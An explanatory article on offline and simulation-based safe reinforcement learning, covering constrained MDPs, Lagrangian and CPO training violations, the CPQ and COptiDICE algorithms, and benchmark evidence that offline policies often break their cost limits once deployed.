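# Offline and Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning as Ways to Avoid Constraint Violations

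## Why train an agent away from the real system?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that is high when the task is going well. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training gradually changes the policy to increase the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

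Most of reinforcement learning's successes, including superhuman play at Go, came in simulators, where a bad move harms nothing. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product in a factory. Some of the actions it tries may damage the arm or the plant, or injure people nearby, and the agent usually finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. Researchers have two main ways to keep these trials off the real system. They can train the agent on a fixed record of past behaviour or in a simulator. In both cases, the real system is at risk only once the trained policy starts to act.

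To state the problem exactly, designers attach a second number to each step, the cost. In the simplest version the cost is 1 for an unsafe step, such as a collision, and 0 for any other. The standard formal problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which asks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \ell .$$

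Here r and c are the reward and cost of taking action a in state s at step t, and 𝔼 is the average over many episodes under policy π. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The designer picks the cost limit ℓ. The expected cost on the left of the constraint is written $J_c(\pi)$. With γ = 1 and a cost of 0 or 1 per step, $J_c(\pi)$ is the average number of unsafe steps in an episode.

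With a limit, the designer specifies how much harm is acceptable, and the algorithm works out how heavily to weigh harm against reward. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step is simpler, but nobody knows the right penalty in advance. Achiam and colleagues tried fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and was penalized for leaving a safe zone. The robot committed a very large number of violations when the penalty was 1, and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5.

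### A limit on an average

The constraint in a CMDP applies to an expectation, so a policy can satisfy it and still take unsafe steps or have some very bad episodes, as long as milder episodes balance them.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which an agent meets a limit on average damage but exceeds that limit in many episodes. The agent has two actions. "Left" earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and the agent then chooses again. "Right" ends the episode. If the average damage per episode may not exceed 5, the best policy that depends only on the current state goes left with probability 5/6 every time. Its average damage is exactly 5. But the chance of going left six times or more is (5/6)⁶, so about a third of episodes exceed 5 units of damage. About one episode in eighteen exceeds 15 units,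 three times the limit.

A different policy goes left exactly five times and then right. It earns the same average reward, and its damage never exceeds 5 in an episode. The agent has to count the damage so far to do this, so Castellano and colleagues add the remaining budget to its observations.

That second policy meets a hard constraint, one that must hold every time. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations, which range in strictness from the CMDP's limit on expected total cost, through a limit on the total cost in every episode, to a limit on the cost at every step. The survey attributes the popularity of the expected total partly to convenience, since it has the same mathematical form as the reward and existing methods can handle it.

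A tight enough limit on average cost also limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step, because that probability is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. With no discounting, a limit of ℓ = 0.05 guarantees that at most one episode in twenty contains an unsafe step, while a limit of ℓ = 25 gives no such guarantee. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows more generally that a suitable choice of cost makes the cumulative constraint imply a probabilistic one, though the two are not equivalent. The most relevant algorithms for learning from fixed data, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) and COptiDICE, both constrain the average, so calling one of their policies "safe" means that its average cost was below ℓ.

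### What it costs to learn on the real system

The commonest way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which replaces the fixed penalty with one that adjusts itself. The agent maximises reward minus λ times cost. The multiplier λ often starts at zero and changes after each round k of training:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi_k)-\ell)\big)$$

where α is a small step size. If the latest policy ran up more cost than ℓ, λ rises and unsafe steps become more expensive to the agent. If the policy came in under ℓ, λ falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violation.

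The penalty weight λ rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. While λ is zero, the agent optimizes only for reward, and it can keep breaking the limit until λ is large enough to affect its behavior. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that proofs of the method's convergence to a compliant policy assume λ changes more slowly than the policy, which implies that many non-compliant policies may come first. The constrained quantity then tends to overshoot the limit and oscillate, because λ accumulates past excesses and so is still high after the quantity has fallen and still low when the quantity climbs again.

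An agent can also start violating constraints when it learns a new skill. In one of Achiam and colleagues' runs, the cost of a Lagrangian-type method stayed close to the limit until about the 350th round, when the four-legged robot learned to run. The cost then spiked because λ could not adjust quickly enough to the new behaviour. Starting λ very high, at 1,000, kept a simpler robot within its limit but could also cut the reward substantially.

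Stooke and colleagues reduced the swings by adjusting λ according to both the current size of the excess and its rate of change, as an industrial controller would. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller for the same problem and leaves trials on real robots for later. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes unstable multipliers as a widely recognised difficulty even in the ordinary method with a single λ. Better control of λ reduces violations during training but does not eliminate them.

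Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced, takes another approach. At each update it uses data from the current policy to predict the cost of nearby policies, then chooses the most rewarding one whose predicted cost is within ℓ. Since the prediction gets worse as the policies move apart, CPO also caps the distance between the old policy and the new one at a value δ. That cap yields a guarantee for every update:

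$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\;\ell+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The quantity ε is the most that the new policy's actions can change the expected cost in any state. The term added to ℓ is the violation that the theorem permits, and it can be large. For example, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this term is about 1,400 times ε, so an ε of only 0.1 would allow a cost 140 units above the limit.

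This is a worst case, and in Achiam and colleagues' own tests CPO kept the cost near the limit. But the algorithm people run only approximates the one in the theorem. A bad step can produce a policy that breaks the limit, and the algorithm then makes an update solely to reduce the cost.

On harder tasks, the approximation errors led CPO to violate its constraints. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei ran CPO and two Lagrangian methods on 18 simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They scored violations on a scale where 0 means compliance and 1 is the excess of an unconstrained agent. At the end of training, CPO scored 0.593 and the Lagrangian methods scored 0.026 and 0.018. CPO therefore did much worse than the Lagrangian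 methods, even though it has a guarantee at every update and they are only supposed to comply in the long run.

A hypothetical warehouse robot has a limit of ℓ = 5 bumps per episode. It averages 20 over its first 1,000 training episodes, and after that its policy complies. By then the robot has made 20,000 bumps, 15,000 more than the limit would have allowed. Anyone who tests only the finished policy will measure an average of 5 and miss these earlier bumps. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers also report the constraint cost over the whole of training.

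Even a training run that never exceeded its limit would do a lot of damage. The simpler robots in Ray and colleagues' tests trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. With 25 unsafe steps permitted per episode, a run could include 250,000 unsafe steps without exceeding the limit. Ray and colleagues write that standard methods that build no model of the world and reuse no old experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". This matters little for a simulated robot, but it is a strong reason to do a real robot's training elsewhere.

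### Learning from a record or in a simulator

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent trains only on a fixed dataset, logged while human operators, an older controller or both ran the system. The policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the log is called the behaviour policy. The agent takes no actions of its own during training.

Learning from a log works only if the log records the right information. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) assumes that every entry gives the state, the action, the next state, the reward and the cost. A log of a warehouse robot's routes and delivery times that leaves out collisions would not be enough to teach another robot to avoid them. The log must also cover enough of the states and actions that a good and safe policy would need. A dataset from very cautious operators may contain few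 examples of what happens near the limits of safety, so some record of past accidents is useful.

Training in a simulator doesn't require such a log, but it does require a model of the dynamics, which is a program that computes the next state from the current state and the action. The agent can then crash any number of times in simulation. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) notes that modern simulators compress hours of real experience into minutes. However, someone has to build the model and make it close enough to reality. Ray and colleagues doubted that this would be possible for very complex systems, or for tasks that depend on how people respond to a machine.

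A training-time violation occurs when the agent exceeds its limit on the real system while it is still learning, and a deployment-time violation occurs when the trained policy exceeds the limit in use. Offline and simulated training both rule out training-time violations because the agent takes no actions on the real system while it learns. The logged data may well contain past violations, but training adds no new ones. The Lagrange multiplier's slow and oscillating adjustment also stops being a hazard. Xu and colleagues remark that the lack of a safety guarantee during training does not matter offline, where only computing time is at stake.

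Training an agent away from the real system does not rule out violations once it is deployed. The Lagrangian update depends on $J_c(\pi_k)$, which on the real system is counted from events that occurred. Away from the real system, it has to be estimated from the log or the simulator. If the estimate is too low, λ settles too low, and training appears to succeed even though the policy exceeds its limit once deployed. Compliance in deployment therefore has to be demonstrated case by case.

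In a simulator, the error comes from the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how the simulator and the real system respond to the same action. The simulator may have friction, motor delay or the weight of a load slightly wrong. If the limit ℓ is 5 bumps, a warehouse robot that averages 4 on a simulated floor might exceed the limit on a more slippery real floor, averaging 7. As and colleagues show that the simulated cost can underestimate the real cost even with domain randomization, which trains the agent across many varied simulators.

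With a fixed dataset, the corresponding source of error is distribution shift, the difference between the states and actions in the training data and those that the new policy meets. Some shift is unavoidable, because a policy that improves on the behaviour policy has to act differently from it. The most dangerous errors concern out-of-distribution actions, which the dataset rarely or never shows in the given state. An agent learning on the real system would try such an action and could correct a wrong prediction about it, but an offline agent cannot. Because training favours the actions that look best, it can then steer the policy towards those whose value it has overestimated. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) warn in *COptiDICE* that a policy which meets its limit on a finite dataset is hard to guarantee safe in the real environment. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) report in *A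 Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* that policies learned offline are often either unsafe or so cautious that they achieve little.

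## How can an agent learn a constrained policy from a fixed dataset?

An offline agent has to judge actions that it cannot try. Most methods use critics for this, which are learned functions that predict the future reward or future cost of taking an action in a state. A cost critic $Q_c$ trains on logged steps, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a cost c and a next state s′. For every step, training moves $Q_c(s,a)$ towards the target

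$$c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\,|\,s')$$

which is the logged cost plus the critic's own prediction of what follows. A reward critic $Q_r$ trains the same way, with r in place of c.

The log supplies everything in this target except a′, the action that the new policy would take in s′. If the log never shows a′ in that state, no data determine $Q_c(s',a')$, and the neural network extrapolates from other actions. Suppose the warehouse robots in a log never drove faster than 1 metre per second in a certain aisle and never hit anything there. That log contains no data that would train a critic to predict a collision at 3 metres per second. If the critic underestimates the risk, the target passes that error to its estimates for logged actions that lead into the aisle.

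### Errors that no new experience corrects

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. The errors can be overestimates or underestimates, but training steers the policy towards the overestimates, and an offline agent cannot correct them. Fujimoto and colleagues tested the effect of extrapolation error on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents used the same standard algorithm and learned from the same growing dataset, but only one chose the actions recorded in it. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent trained on a million steps of expert behaviour. It soon moved to actions that the expert never took, because the critic predicted high values for them, and it failed to learn the task.

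When an agent estimates cost, the dangerous errors are underestimates. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use a hazard critic, which predicts the worst future violation instead of the total cost. They point out that searching all possible actions for the lowest predicted hazard includes actions that aren't in the dataset and makes states look safer than they are.

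Cost is also harder to learn than reward because the constraint limits its absolute level. If a critic overestimates the reward of every action by 3, the best action still ranks first. But if it underestimates every cost by 3 and the limit ℓ is 10, a policy with a true cost of 12 appears to cost 9, and training accepts it. If it overestimates every cost by 3, a compliant policy that costs 8 appears to cost 11, and training gives up reward to fix a violation that doesn't exist. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) use this argument in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* to explain why offline policies tend to be either unsafe or overcautious.

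### When staying close to the data conflicts with the limit

The obvious remedy for extrapolation error is to keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy, where the critics have data. Combining this with a cost limit gives a problem with two constraints:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\,[Q_r(s,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[Q_c(s,a)]\le\ell,\qquad D(\pi,\pi_\beta)\le\xi$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy, D measures how far the new policy departs from it, and ξ is a small allowance. A Lagrangian method would give each constraint its own multiplier.

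Xu and colleagues show that the two constraints, staying close to the behaviour policy and keeping cost within the limit, can be incompatible. Suppose half the logged episodes come from a careful operator and have a cost of 4 each, while the other half come from a reckless one and have a cost of 24 each. The behaviour policy then has an average cost of 14, so a policy that closely matches it breaks a limit of ℓ = 10. In their tests of one such method, the two multipliers rose alternately as training pushed the policy towards satisfying first one constraint and then the other, leaving the reward with little influence.

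Deleting the reckless episodes would remove the conflict, but those episodes often contain the most rewarding behaviour. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as an inherent trade-off in the field. A better learner would keep all the data and combine the safe parts of reckless episodes with the rest. For example, a reckless driver may take an excellent route through the warehouse and drive dangerously only at the last corner.

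### CPQ: treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

Xu and colleagues' algorithm, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), drops the requirement that the learned policy match the behaviour policy. It assigns a high cost to unfamiliar actions, so a single cost test can exclude both these actions and those that are unsafe according to the data.

CPQ first trains a conditional variational autoencoder on the log to detect out-of-distribution actions. The autoencoder has two neural networks: an encoder that turns a state and action into a short code, which is a probability distribution, and a decoder that reconstructs the action from the code. Training pulls the codes of logged actions towards a standard normal distribution. CPQ later samples actions from the policy it is training and encodes them. If an action's code differs from the standard normal by more than a threshold d, CPQ flags the action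 as out-of-distribution.

The cost critic then trains on two terms:

$$\min_{Q_c}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big]\;-\;\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{flagged}}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]$$

The squared error keeps the predictions for logged actions close to the data, while the other term pushes up the predicted cost of flagged actions. The weight η increases until that cost averages 1.5 × ℓ, well over the limit. This approach adapts an idea from conservative Q-learning, an earlier method that handles only reward. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that conservative Q-learning lowers the predicted reward of the actions it penalizes, while the ordinary training error keeps the predictions for familiar actions close to the data. CPQ instead raises predicted cost, because being pessimistic about a cost means assuming it is high. It also needs the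 detector, since raising the predicted cost of everything the policy does would penalize familiar actions too.

Next, CPQ changes the target of the reward critic to

$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{Q_c(s',a')\le\ell\}\;Q_r(s',a')\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. An action therefore gets no credit for later reward if it leads to a state where the policy would take an unsafe or unfamiliar action. Finally, the policy trains to maximise the filtered value $\mathbf{1}\{Q_c(s,a)\le\ell\}\,Q_r(s,a)$.

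Xu and colleagues first tried a Lagrange multiplier instead of the filter, and it worked badly. Raising the predicted cost of flagged actions also raises the predicted cost of familiar actions that resemble them. The size of every such distortion affects the multiplier, while the filter depends only on whether a prediction is above or below ℓ.

In a hypothetical state with ℓ = 10 and three possible actions, the push raises the predicted cost of the unfamiliar action to 15.

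| Action | Predicted reward | Predicted cost | True cost | Cost after CPQ's push | Filtered value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar and safe | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| B: familiar and unsafe | 9 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| C: unfamiliar | 12 | 4 | 20 | 15 | 0 |

A naive learner that trusts its critics rules out B and chooses C, which has the highest predicted reward and the lowest predicted cost. Adding a Lagrangian penalty does not change this choice, because C has the highest predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost for every λ ≥ 0. Once deployed, the naive policy incurs a cost of 20, twice the limit, whereas CPQ chooses A.

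This result depends on the detector. If it fails to flag C, C's predicted cost stays at 4, C passes the filter with a value of 12, and CPQ makes the same mistake as the naive learner. If it flags A by mistake, A's predicted cost also rises to 15, all three actions have a filtered value of 0, and CPQ ranks the safe action no higher than the other two. In a state with another safe but less rewarding action, the same false alarm would make CPQ choose that action and lose reward.

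In Xu and colleagues' own tests, the cost of CPQ's policies sometimes fell below the limit, which they attribute to the detector wrongly flagging familiar actions as unfamiliar. CPQ was even more cautious in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), where it met the limit on all nine simulated driving tasks but earned a negative return on each.

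Replacing a value with zero is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume when they define the problem. Suppose we subtract 20 from every reward, perhaps to penalize energy use. The predicted rewards become −15, −11 and −8. A keeps its value of −15, while B and C still get 0, so CPQ now ranks the two actions it should reject above A. If episodes have a fixed length, adding a constant to the reward at every step can avoid this without changing the ranking of policies.

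Later methods change the parts of this design that cause problems. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses an autoencoder to generate unsafe and unfamiliar actions, then raises their predicted cost and lowers their predicted reward. Keswani and colleagues avoid evaluating their hazard critic on unseen actions during its training. For each state, they estimate a value near the low end of the logged actions' hazards, using a regression that penalizes errors more heavily in one direction than the other. This approximates the hazard of the safest action that the data support, without a detector.

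Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The cost was the torque applied to the joints, which a designer might limit to make the motors last longer, and the limit ℓ was 30. Each dataset had 2 million steps. Half came from a policy trained with Constrained Policy Optimization to respect the limit, and half from a policy trained for reward alone, which exceeded it.

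CPQ earned more reward than two methods that combined a Lagrangian with staying close to the data, and it kept within the limit. An earlier offline method without protection against unfamiliar actions diverged on all three robots. CPQ also did better than simple imitation of the safe half of the data, so it learned something useful from the unsafe half. It still worked when Xu and colleagues changed ℓ. But torque is a fairly easy cost to predict, because it depends directly on the action and builds up at every step. Collisions, by contrast, may appear only a few times in a log and can come long after the actions that caused them.

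### COptiDICE: reweighting the log

COptiDICE, introduced by Lee and colleagues, starts from how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. These frequencies form the policy's stationary distribution:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

The factor (1 − γ) makes the frequencies add up to 1. The average cost under this distribution equals $(1-\gamma)J_c(\pi)$, so a limit of ℓ on the total cost becomes a limit of (1 − γ)ℓ on the average cost per step. COptiDICE looks for the distribution d that solves

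$$\max_{d\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}_{d}[r(s,a)]-\beta\,D_f(d\,\|\,d^D)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{d}[c(s,a)]\le(1-\gamma)\ell$$

where $d^D$ is the distribution of states and actions in the dataset. The divergence $D_f$ is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate, and β sets how heavily that separation counts against the reward. A further set of constraints requires the time spent in each state to match the rate at which episodes start there or arrive from other states. Without them, d could put all its weight on a rewarding state that no policy can reach.

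Sampling from d would require running the new policy, so the agent instead weights each logged step by the correction $w(s,a)=d(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$. If the new policy would take an action in a state twice as often as in the log, w = 2 and the logged cost of that step counts double. The new policy's average cost is the average of w × c over the log. This is a form of off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected by one policy to estimate how another would perform.

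For fixed multipliers, the best weights have an explicit formula. With the divergence that Lee and colleagues used in their smaller experiments, it is

$$w(s,a)=\max\!\Big(0,\;1+\frac{e(s,a)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad e(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s)$$

The function ν gives the multipliers for the constraints on visits and acts as a value for each state. The quantity e therefore measures how much better an action is than the baseline for that state, after subtracting a penalty of λ per unit of cost. With β = 0.5, an action with e = 0.5 gets a weight of 2, and one with e = −0.5 gets a weight of 0.

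Every term uses logged actions and next states, so training never has to evaluate an action outside the log. Training also solves one minimisation problem instead of using separate objectives for the policy, critic and λ. The cost estimate depends on w being a true ratio of visit frequencies. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) shows that some newer variants lose this property.

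A finite log can still be lucky. If a risky action happened to cause few collisions in the recorded episodes, the estimated cost will be too low, and training will give more weight to the steps that look cheap. COptiDICE therefore compares the limit with an upper bound on the cost. To compute the bound, it searches for the distribution $\tilde p$ over logged steps that makes the estimate as bad as possible:

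$$\max_{\tilde p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[w(s,a)\,c(s,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,d^D)\le\epsilon$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the reweighted log is from the original, and ε caps that distance. The reweighted log must also satisfy its own version of the constraints on visits.

Suppose 8% of logged steps are unsafe, every w is 1 and the limit per step is 0.1. The plain estimate is 0.08, which is within the limit. If we ignore the constraints on visits, ε = 0.01 lets the search raise the share of unsafe steps to about 12.1%. This puts the bound above the limit, so λ rises and training makes the policy more careful. With ε = 0.0001, the bound is only about 0.084, so the policy meets the limit. In their smaller experiments, Lee and colleagues set ε to 0.1 divided by the number of logged episodes, so these two values correspond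 to 10 and 1,000 episodes, and the algorithm becomes less cautious as the data grow.

The steps above produce a set of weights, but a robot needs a policy it can run. For continuous actions, COptiDICE trains one by weighted imitation, maximising the average of $w(s,a)\log\pi(a\,|\,s)$ over the logged data. The policy learns to copy logged actions in proportion to their weights and ignores those with zero weight.

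Lee and colleagues first ran tests on 10,000 randomly generated CMDPs, each with 50 states, four actions and a cost limit of 0.1 per step. The datasets held 10 to 2,000 episodes from a policy with a cost of either 0.09, just within the limit, or 0.11, just over it. A method that fitted a model to the data and used it without allowing for its errors broke the limit badly when data were scarce. Staying close to the data helped when the data policy met the limit but tended to reproduce the violation when it didn't. With the 0.11 policy's data, only the full COptiDICE generally met the limit, and it gave up some reward to do so when the dataset was very small. However, Lee and colleagues report the mean cost over all 10,000 problems, and a mean below 0.1 is compatible with violations in many of them.

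They then tested COptiDICE on four simulated control tasks from the Real-World RL suite: balancing a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid robot. The limits allowed 10% of steps to be unsafe in the first two tasks and 30% in the others. In the main datasets, 80% of the episodes complied with the limit. Plain imitation generally complied but earned little reward. COptiDICE without the upper bound often broke the limit, even though its training included the cost constraint. The full version complied more reliably than the version without the bound, and it earned much more reward than imitation.

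On the two-legged walker, Lee and colleagues also reduced the share of compliant episodes to 50% and then to 20%. Both reward and cost rose for every method as that share fell. The version without the upper bound committed severe violations when most episodes were non-compliant, while the full version was more robust across all three mixtures.

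## Do policies learned offline keep to their limits when they act?

CPQ and COptiDICE both did well when their inventors tested them on a handful of simulated robots. The results were much less favourable in the first broad public test. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared the two algorithms with several others on 38 simulated tasks. Researchers call this benchmark OSRL, after its library of algorithms, or DSRL, after its datasets.

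The tasks come from three simulators. Safety Gymnasium supplies 21, in which robots reach goals, press buttons, push boxes, circle inside a boundary or run under a speed limit. Bullet Safety Gym supplies eight running and circling tasks with shorter episodes, and MetaDrive supplies nine driving tasks. Liu and colleagues produced the data by training agents through trial and error, with several constrained algorithms and many different limits. They pooled the recorded episodes and removed near-duplicates, which left more than 75,000 episodes ranging from cautious to reckless.

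They then trained every offline algorithm with three values of the cost limit ℓ (20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere) and three random seeds, and ran each policy for 20 episodes. They report normalized cost, which is the measured cost divided by ℓ, so a value above 1 means the policy broke the limit. Each reported figure averages over all three limits, so it can fall below 1 even if the strictest limit is broken. For example, an algorithm whose policies incur a cost of 30 per episode at every limit would have normalized costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 in Safety Gymnasium, which average 0.875.

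The table compares CPQ and COptiDICE with two methods that imitate logged behaviour. BC-Safe copies actions only from episodes that stayed within the limit. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) is a neural network that predicts the next action from recent states and actions, the reward it should still earn, and the cost it may still incur. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the lowest on record for the task and 1 is the highest.

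| Method | Safety Gymnasium: cost (reward) | Bullet Safety Gym: cost (reward) | MetaDrive: cost (reward) | Tasks with average cost above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.75 (0.34) | 0.82 (0.52) | 0.58 (0.18) | 7 of 38 |
| CDT | 1.06 (0.54) | 1.04 (0.68) | 0.80 (0.42) | 17 of 38 |
| CPQ | 2.79 (0.27) | 1.12 (0.33) | 0.06 (−0.06) | 18 of 38 |
| COptiDICE | 2.65 (0.37) | 2.55 (0.55) | 2.77 (0.58) | 30 of 38 |

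On the 15 Safety Gymnasium tasks that Liu and colleagues selected for their main results, the average costs were 0.60, 1.01, 3.15 and 1.54, in the same order. COptiDICE does much worse over all 21 tasks, mainly because its costs on four circling tasks were 5.5 to 8.6 times the limit.

CPQ failed in two opposite ways. On the two CarButton tasks, in which a simulated car has to press the right buttons among hazards, it earned more reward than any other method, but its costs were 9.66 and 12.51 times the limit. In MetaDrive, both its cost and its reward were almost zero. Cost there comes from collisions, leaving the road and speeding, all of which a car can avoid by making no progress. Liu and colleagues attribute both failures to errors in the cost critic, whose estimates can be too low on one task and too high on another.

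Costs generally fell as Liu and colleagues gave the algorithms more episodes, and CPQ was among the most sensitive to a small dataset. To imitate faulty records, the researchers also relabelled up to 10 per cent of the high-cost episodes as low-cost and high-reward. On Safety Gymnasium, this sharply raised CPQ's cost and cut its reward. A sensor that misses some collisions could corrupt a real log in a similar way.

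### Why violations return

An offline agent learns only from the states in its log, but once it acts, its own actions determine which states come next. Suppose a warehouse robot turns slightly late at a corner and ends up closer to a shelf than any logged robot did. The policy has no data for that position, so its next action is less reliable and may take the robot even further from the positions in the log.

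Such errors compound over an episode. Suppose a policy has a chance ε of straying from familiar states at each step and, in the worst case, every step after that is unsafe. If εT is small, an episode of T steps then contains about εT²/2 unsafe steps on average. With ε = 0.001, that is about 5 unsafe steps in a 100-step episode. In a 1,000-step episode, εT is too large for the approximation, and the exact formula gives about 370.

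Results on the circling tasks are consistent with this explanation. Liu and colleagues note that the tasks are defined almost identically in the two robot simulators, yet algorithms that comply in Bullet Safety Gym often fail in Safety Gymnasium, which has longer episodes. For the simulated car, CDT's cost was 0.95 in Bullet Safety Gym, where episodes last 300 steps, and 1.73 and 2.53 in the two Safety Gymnasium versions, where they last 500. The simulators also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of episode length.

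Xu and colleagues' theoretical analysis of CPQ does not cover this drift. They set unfamiliar states aside, on the grounds that training uses only states from the dataset. Their safety result is that, after enough training,

$$\hat V_c(s)\le\ell\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ in the dataset,}$$

where $\hat V_c(s)$ is the cost critic's average prediction for the actions the policy would take in s. The proof follows from CPQ's filter: if the policy takes only actions with a predicted cost within ℓ, the average prediction is within ℓ too. The policy can still break the limit if those predictions are too low, or if it reaches states outside the dataset.

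A companion theorem shows that CPQ can push the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions above ℓ, but it assumes that the behaviour policy has some chance, however small, of taking them. The theorem therefore does not cover actions that the behaviour policy would never take.

BC-Safe has no critic, so it avoids the critic's errors, and it broke the limit on the fewest tasks. Its rewards were low because it learns nothing from unsafe episodes. It can also imitate behavior that was safe only by luck. Liu and colleagues point out that many Safety Gymnasium tasks have random layouts, and some episodes have few violations only because the robot happened to start with a clear path to the goal.

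Suppose a logged robot always drives straight ahead, incurring a cost of 0 in half the layouts and 40 in the rest, for an average of 20. If the limit ℓ is 10, BC-Safe keeps only the episodes with a clear path. It learns to drive straight ahead and has no examples of what to do when a hazard is in the way, so its own average cost could easily be 20 again.

### Later methods and their results

Some researchers try to estimate a policy's cost more accurately. To stabilize training, some newer variants of methods like COptiDICE use a semi-gradient, which ignores part of the gradient. Kim and colleagues show that the resulting weights capture how the new policy changes the choice of action within each state, but not how often it visits that state.

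For example, suppose that logged warehouse robots spend 5% of their steps in a risky aisle, where half of all steps are unsafe, and their average cost is 0.025 per step. A new policy enters the aisle more often but behaves the same way once inside. It spends 40% of its steps there, so its true cost is 0.2 per step. The semi-gradient weights inside the aisle stay at 1 because the actions there have not changed, so the estimated cost is still 0.025. With a limit of 0.1 per step, training would accept this policy even though its true cost is twice the limit.

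Kim and colleagues' algorithm, CORSDICE, computes a second weight for each state from the requirement that visits to the state match arrivals there. The product of the two weights accounts for the extra time in the aisle. In tests on three simulated robots, this correction cut the typical error in estimated reward from 91 to 21, from 88 to 26 and from 112 to 9. CORSDICE uses the same weights to estimate cost. With OSRL's three limits and five seeds, its average cost was below the limit on all 38 tasks.

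That result depends on how Kim and colleagues chose the regularization strength, which controls how closely the policy follows the data. They tried several values and reported the highest-reward version that met the limit in testing. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real system every such test would mean running a policy that might be unsafe. They tuned the competing methods with the same computing budget and gave them ten times as many training updates as in OSRL, yet CPQ still reached 8.26 and 5.03 times the limit on the CarButton tasks.

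Another approach is to learn more from safe episodes. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that CDT treats the cost limit as a target to hit. With a target of 20, CDT relies mainly on logged episodes that cost about 20, and there may be few of them. Their method, B2R, discards episodes above the limit and relabels the rest so that they all start with the full budget of 20. An episode that cost 5, for example, ends with 15 unused. The network can then learn from every safe episode how to act under a limit of 20.

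B2R's average cost, again taken over OSRL's three limits, stayed within the limit on 35 of the 38 tasks. It exceeded the limit on CarCircle1 (2.14), CarCircle2 (1.90) and AntCircle (1.36). Su and colleagues explain that high reward in those datasets comes with high-cost actions, and that the data contain too few examples of the precise control needed near the boundary.

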